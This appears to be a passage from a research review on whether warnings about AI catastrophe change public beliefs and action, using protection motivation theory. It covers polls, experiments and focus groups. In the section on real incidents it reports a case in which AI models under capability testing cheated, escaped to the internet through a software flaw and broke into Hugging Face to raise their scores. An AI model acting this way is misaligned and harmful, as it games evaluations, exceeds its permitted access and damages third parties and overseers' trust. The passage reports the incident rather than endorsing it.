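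The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Participants chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so the median moved by only one step. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Agreement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority began at 93% and had little room to rise, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

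Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The two groups had started with similar estimates, so the gap opened during the event. Something similar may happen with professionals. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read material on AI safety became slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance.

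The Harvard study had no control group either, and people who attend a talk on a book with that title are not typical of the public. Only about half of the 180 people present completed both surveys. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after hearing the talk, although their answers were anonymous. The survey also told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

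### How long do the effects last?

All of these researchers measured beliefs shortly after the warning. The Existential Risk Observatory did not follow up with its participants, but cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

Newer evidence on persuasion in general is less encouraging. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed an issue with an AI system or a human persuader. Among the 2,782 people contacted again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the 6.8-point rise in the American and Dutch study faded at similar rates, between about a third of a point and one point would remain. The comparison is loose because the experiments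 tested conversations, not warnings about AI.

People rarely hear a warning only once, however, and repeated news coverage could sustain a belief. The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked awareness by asking people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years and counting those who mention AI, robots or computers. The share was about 7% in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reported a later increase to 24%, and the group has since reported that awareness seemed to be rising faster than in the previous two years. It tentatively attributed this to advances in AI and a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems, as well as media attention, so warnings alone can't explain the increase.

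However, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. People may think of AI more readily when asked about extinction and still worry less about losing control of it.

Recent American polls also suggest that participants would start with different views if the older experiments were repeated today. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a September poll, taken after warnings from industry figures, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% placed AI among their top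 two issues.

Support for government oversight is already high, ranging from 59% to 78% depending on the wording in *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Roniger's articles might have smaller effects now, because warnings have less room to increase support and a control group today will include many people who have already heard the arguments. Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), so warnings have more room to increase support for stricter policies.

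### Which parts of PMT did the researchers test?

| Part of PMT | Treatment in the studies of AI warnings |
|---|---|
| Perceived severity | Nobody varied it separately. Hoes and Gilardi measured it as "impact". |
| Perceived vulnerability | Nobody varied it separately. Most researchers measured it as the probability of catastrophe. |
| Rewards of carrying on | Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about AI's benefits, but did not combine them with a warning. |
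| Response efficacy | Roniger varied it together with tone, and measured it for regulation. |
| Self-efficacy | Left out |
| Response cost | Left out |
| Fear | Roniger varied it together with the content of the articles, and measured it. |
| Maladaptive responses | Left out, unless distrust of the fearful article counts as one |
| Protection motivation | Roniger measured intentions to learn and talk about the risk. The Existential Risk Observatory measured intentions to vote in a referendum on a pause. |

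The warnings combined the claim that a catastrophe was possible with the claim that it would be terrible, much like the lung cancer films whose components Rogers wanted to study separately. Severity is hard to vary for extinction because the outcome can hardly get worse. Probability would be easier to vary, because researchers could give groups different expert estimates and see whether policy support changed with the estimates, but none did.

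Even the measures of vulnerability are approximate. In PMT, vulnerability means a person's own chance of harm, but Georgiadis asked about extinction at any time in the next century. A 70-year-old could think extinction very likely in that period but expect to die before it happens.

Support for a policy is not quite protection motivation either, since people can agree that a federal agency should regulate AI without committing to do anything themselves. Self-efficacy would matter for writing to a representative or joining a campaign, but the researchers did not ask people whether they felt able to do such things. They also did not ask what downsides people expected from a pause, such as delayed medicines or lost jobs.

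## What leads people who are worried about AI to act?

Most people want governments to regulate AI, whether or not they worry about it. Researchers know much less about what leads people to take action, such as writing to a legislator. When people can handle an AI threat themselves, for example by learning new skills, the beliefs that PMT describes predict their stated intentions fairly well. The theory fits catastrophic AI threats less easily, because the response has to be collective and its success depends on governments and companies.

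### Writing to a legislator

Suppose a campaign group asks a woman to write to her legislator in support of a law that would require safety tests for advanced AI. She thinks an AI catastrophe would be as bad as possible, so her perceived severity is at its maximum. Her perceived vulnerability depends on whether she expects a catastrophe in her lifetime. She has enough self-efficacy to act, since she knows how to send an email. The response cost is half an hour of her time, plus any benefits of AI she thinks the law would delay.

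Carrying on as before has an unusual reward for someone worried about AI, because they can benefit from other people's efforts. If other people's letters persuade the legislature, someone who didn't write will be just as safe as those who did. By contrast, someone who doesn't back up their laptop can't recover their files from other people's backups.

Response efficacy is the hardest part because it combines two beliefs. The first is that the law would reduce the danger, which depends on whether officials enforce it, companies obey it and other countries adopt something similar. The second is that her letter would make the law more likely to pass. She can be confident that the law would work and still think her letter is pointless. Roniger's finding that support for a regulator was associated with confidence in regulation concerns only the first belief.

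Suppose, for illustration, she thinks the law would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, and that her letter raises the chance of the law passing by one in a million. The letter then lowers her own risk by 0.05 × 0.000001, or one in 20 million, which hardly justifies spending half an hour on it. But it lowers everybody else's risk by the same amount, which across eight billion people would save 400 lives on average. PMT predicts that she won't write if the theory covers only threats to herself, but Rogers later proposed that it also covers threats to other people, which would give her a good reason to write. Few people would do this calculation, though, and someone sending one letter among thousands is unlikely to feel that she is saving 400 lives.

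Telling a pollster that you support AI regulation takes little effort. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found strong support for regulating AI in all of them, especially among people who saw AI as a high risk. When people chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals, they were 12 percentage points more likely to pick those that put safety ahead of innovation. This preference was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them personally, which fits the claim in protection motivation theory that people are more motivated to act when they feel vulnerable to a threat. Lundgren and Tallberg did not measure response efficacy, the belief that a response would work. They did ask about trust in government, which might be a rough substitute, and found that it made no significant difference to support for regulation.

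A German survey suggests that worry may add little to support for AI regulation when support is already high. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023, using a model of which answers depend on which others. About 90% of people wanted legal requirements for AI. The best predictor of support was people's opinion of the European Union's planned AI rules, which accounted for 32.9% of the variation. Legal requirements had the support of 93.4% of those who thought the rules were not strict enough, 92.2% of those who found them appropriate and 72.9% of those who found them too strict.

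Fear that AI could become uncontrollable strongly predicted what people thought of the EU rules, but accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in support for legal requirements. This is because fearful people mostly called the rules "not strict enough" where others called them "appropriate", and both groups wanted legal requirements almost equally. The figures in Cremaschi and colleagues imply that about 91% of the most fearful people and 88% of the least fearful supported legal requirements.

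However, thinking that rules are adequate differs from response efficacy, the belief that they will work. Someone may call a rule too strict because they expect it to be very effective. Also, about 77% of the Germans had never heard of the EU rules before the interviewer asked about them.

### Threats that people can answer alone

PMT is easier to apply when the threat is to a person's own career or coursework. Two surveys published in 2026 use it to study how students respond to AI. *AI anxiety and AI learning intention among Chinese university students* (Wu and He, 2026) surveys 350 undergraduates about the risk that AI poses to their job prospects and treats learning about AI as the protective response. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (Du, 2026) surveys 432 students about errors and made-up references in AI-generated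 content and treats checking the content as the protective response.

The table shows how strongly each belief was associated with protection motivation. A figure of 0.20 means that when a belief is one standard deviation higher and the other beliefs stay the same, motivation is 0.20 standard deviations higher.

| Belief or feeling | Learning about AI (Wu and He) | Checking AI content (Du) |
|---|---|---|
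| Perceived severity | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Rewards of carrying on | Not measured | −0.21 |
| Response efficacy | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.24 |
| Self-efficacy | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Response cost | Not measured | −0.18 |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.11 | Not measured |

Protection motivation in turn went with the intention to learn about AI (0.47) and to check its output (0.52).

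Du's results match the theory on every belief, including the two that security researchers most often leave out. The averages suggest why students may not check much. On a five-point scale, they tended to agree that checking works (3.71), but also that it takes effort (3.69) and that skipping it saves time (3.82). Their intention to check had the lowest average (3.21).

The weak result for response efficacy in the other survey is harder to explain. Wu and He suggest that most students already accept that learning about AI is useful, so this belief does little to motivate them. But average answers to every question were between 4.2 and 4.6 on a seven-point scale, barely above neutral. Their other suggestion, that students may not know how well learning about AI would protect them, is more convincing. Learning about AI takes years and has an uncertain payoff, whereas checking a reference is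 a single act with a quick result. The payoff from writing to a legislator would be even less certain.

As in most PMT research on security, students answered all the questions at once, and nobody observed whether they took a course or looked up a reference. The links between motivation and intention are also less impressive than they seem, because Du measured motivation with statements like "I am motivated to use AIGC cautiously in my learning activities", which is already close to an intention to check.

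### Why worried parents still pay for AI

Learning about AI protects a student's job prospects partly by putting her ahead of other students. If every student does it, the advantage shrinks, but any student who stops will fall behind. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of competition among parents of teenagers.

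In the first experiment, 993 American parents read that AI tools improve students' writing while they use them. About half also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI for a semester scored nearly 20% lower on a later quantitative reasoning test taken without it. The parents then stated the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. Depending on a random draw, they received either the subscription or money, so it was in their interest to answer honestly.

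The warning made parents' beliefs about AI's effect on cognitive skills more negative by 0.43 standard deviations, but had virtually no effect on what they would pay (p = 0.747). It did raise the share of parents who would have preferred that no student could use AI tools, which was 57% among those who read the warning and 44% among the others.

Parents would pay more when more teenagers used AI. The amount rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of teenagers using it, and was over 60% higher when 80% used it than when 20% did. In another experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether parents took popularity as a sign of quality. They told some parents that 40% of teenagers used AI and others that 80% did. The higher figure did not improve parents' opinion of the product or change their support for a ban. When asked why they allowed AI but favoured a ban, parents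 most often mentioned the fear of falling behind, though only about 20% did so.

Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using AI lowers a child's lasting reasoning skill by 2 points. A child who is the only one using it gains 3 points by getting ahead, and a child who is the only one not using it loses 4 by falling behind.

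| | Other children don't use AI | Other children use AI |
|---|---|---|
| A parent's own child doesn't | 0 | −4 |
| A parent's own child does | 3 − 2 = 1 | −2 |

Each parent does better by allowing AI, whatever other families do. But if they all allow it, every child ends up at −2, whereas a ban would leave them all at 0. Suppose a warning raises parents' estimate of the lasting harm from 1 point to 2. A ban becomes twice as valuable to them, but allowing AI is still each parent's best choice.

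By this calculation, the warning should still have lowered what parents would pay, because it makes using AI less of an advantage. Perhaps three months seemed too short to do lasting harm, or parents were thinking mainly about the next exam. In a later experiment with a stronger warning, parents would pay less, though the amount still rose with the number of other teenagers using AI.

PMT can accommodate the results of Bursztyn and colleagues if it includes costs and rewards, although they did not set out to test the theory. The warning changed the parents' threat appraisal. Parents who refused AI on their own would face a high response cost because their child might fall behind, and a ban would remove that cost. A survey that measured only severity, vulnerability and the two efficacy beliefs would miss this cost. However, the researchers did not ask parents to campaign for a ban.

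### Which warnings do people find compelling?

PMT suggests that messages meant to get people to campaign should explain both the danger and what would reduce it. YouTube videos about AI seldom did this well in 2018, when public attention to AI had reached a temporary peak. Schwarz and Unselt (2024), in *Rage against the machine?*, sorted videos from that year into four types: high-threat, high-efficacy, balanced and no-threat. The balanced and no-threat types were the most common. They were mostly positive or neutral about AI, and Schwarz and Unselt judged that they didn't adequately address either the risks or what society should do about them.

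Warnings have since become much more prominent, and campaigners disagree about which dangers to stress. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

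Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, while inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain this partly with terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and defensive, so they minimise or reject the message and hold more tightly to their existing beliefs. This resembles the EPPM's account of people who manage their fear instead of the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress seem unrealistic, and that they engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives.

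The ranking does not test the explanation that people avoid thinking about death, and Trippenbach and colleagues call their use of the theory "inferential". Some of their own evidence counts against it. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet messages about them did better than those about existential risk. When focus groups discussed children, participants repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had died by suicide. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is also a problem for the explanation, because Trippenbach and colleagues consider it a successful warning. They reply that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is a good argument that personal experience matters, but it does not show that people avoid thinking about death.

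Personal relevance is therefore the more convincing explanation. It resembles perceived vulnerability in PMT, and it fits the finding that concrete security warnings work better than abstract ones.

A forced ranking also can't show whether a message persuades people. One theme has to come last even if all 18 messages are persuasive, and there was no control group that saw none of them. Extinction warnings could come last and still increase support for regulation, as Roniger's articles did. Each theme was also tested with only three messages, so a single unpopular one about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

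Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with jobs and children, then push for measures such as safety testing and independent audits that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Their preference for this strategy may have influenced how they read the results. They acknowledge that such a campaign could stall at smaller measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore persuade someone to take an AI course, as Wu and He's students intended to, without making them any more likely to write to a legislator.

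### When there is a real incident to point to

A real event can make a catastrophe seem less far-fetched. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. In July, they heard that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

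In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of an AI system that had escaped from a test and hacked a company called Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

The incident did happen, as Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, and the models tried to cheat. They used a previously unknown flaw in a service for downloading software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get information that raised their scores. The immediate consequences were limited, but experts told Booth that missing details made the severity hard to judge.

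In PMT's terms, the story probably raised perceived vulnerability. But the comparison is weak evidence for this, because focus groups are small and Engagious gives no participant numbers or scores. The August script also differed in admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction, and in calling AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. A better test would randomly assign people to hear about either the incident or the executives, with the rest of the script unchanged.

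In July, participants already backed all six policies Engagious proposed, whether or not they were worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis. This is similar to the German result, and it leaves open whether worry makes people more willing to put effort into a cause they already support. Engagious does not report whether anyone later contacted a legislator or joined a campaign.

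Participants' remaining doubts were mostly about response efficacy. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement, which an individual can influence even less than a national law.
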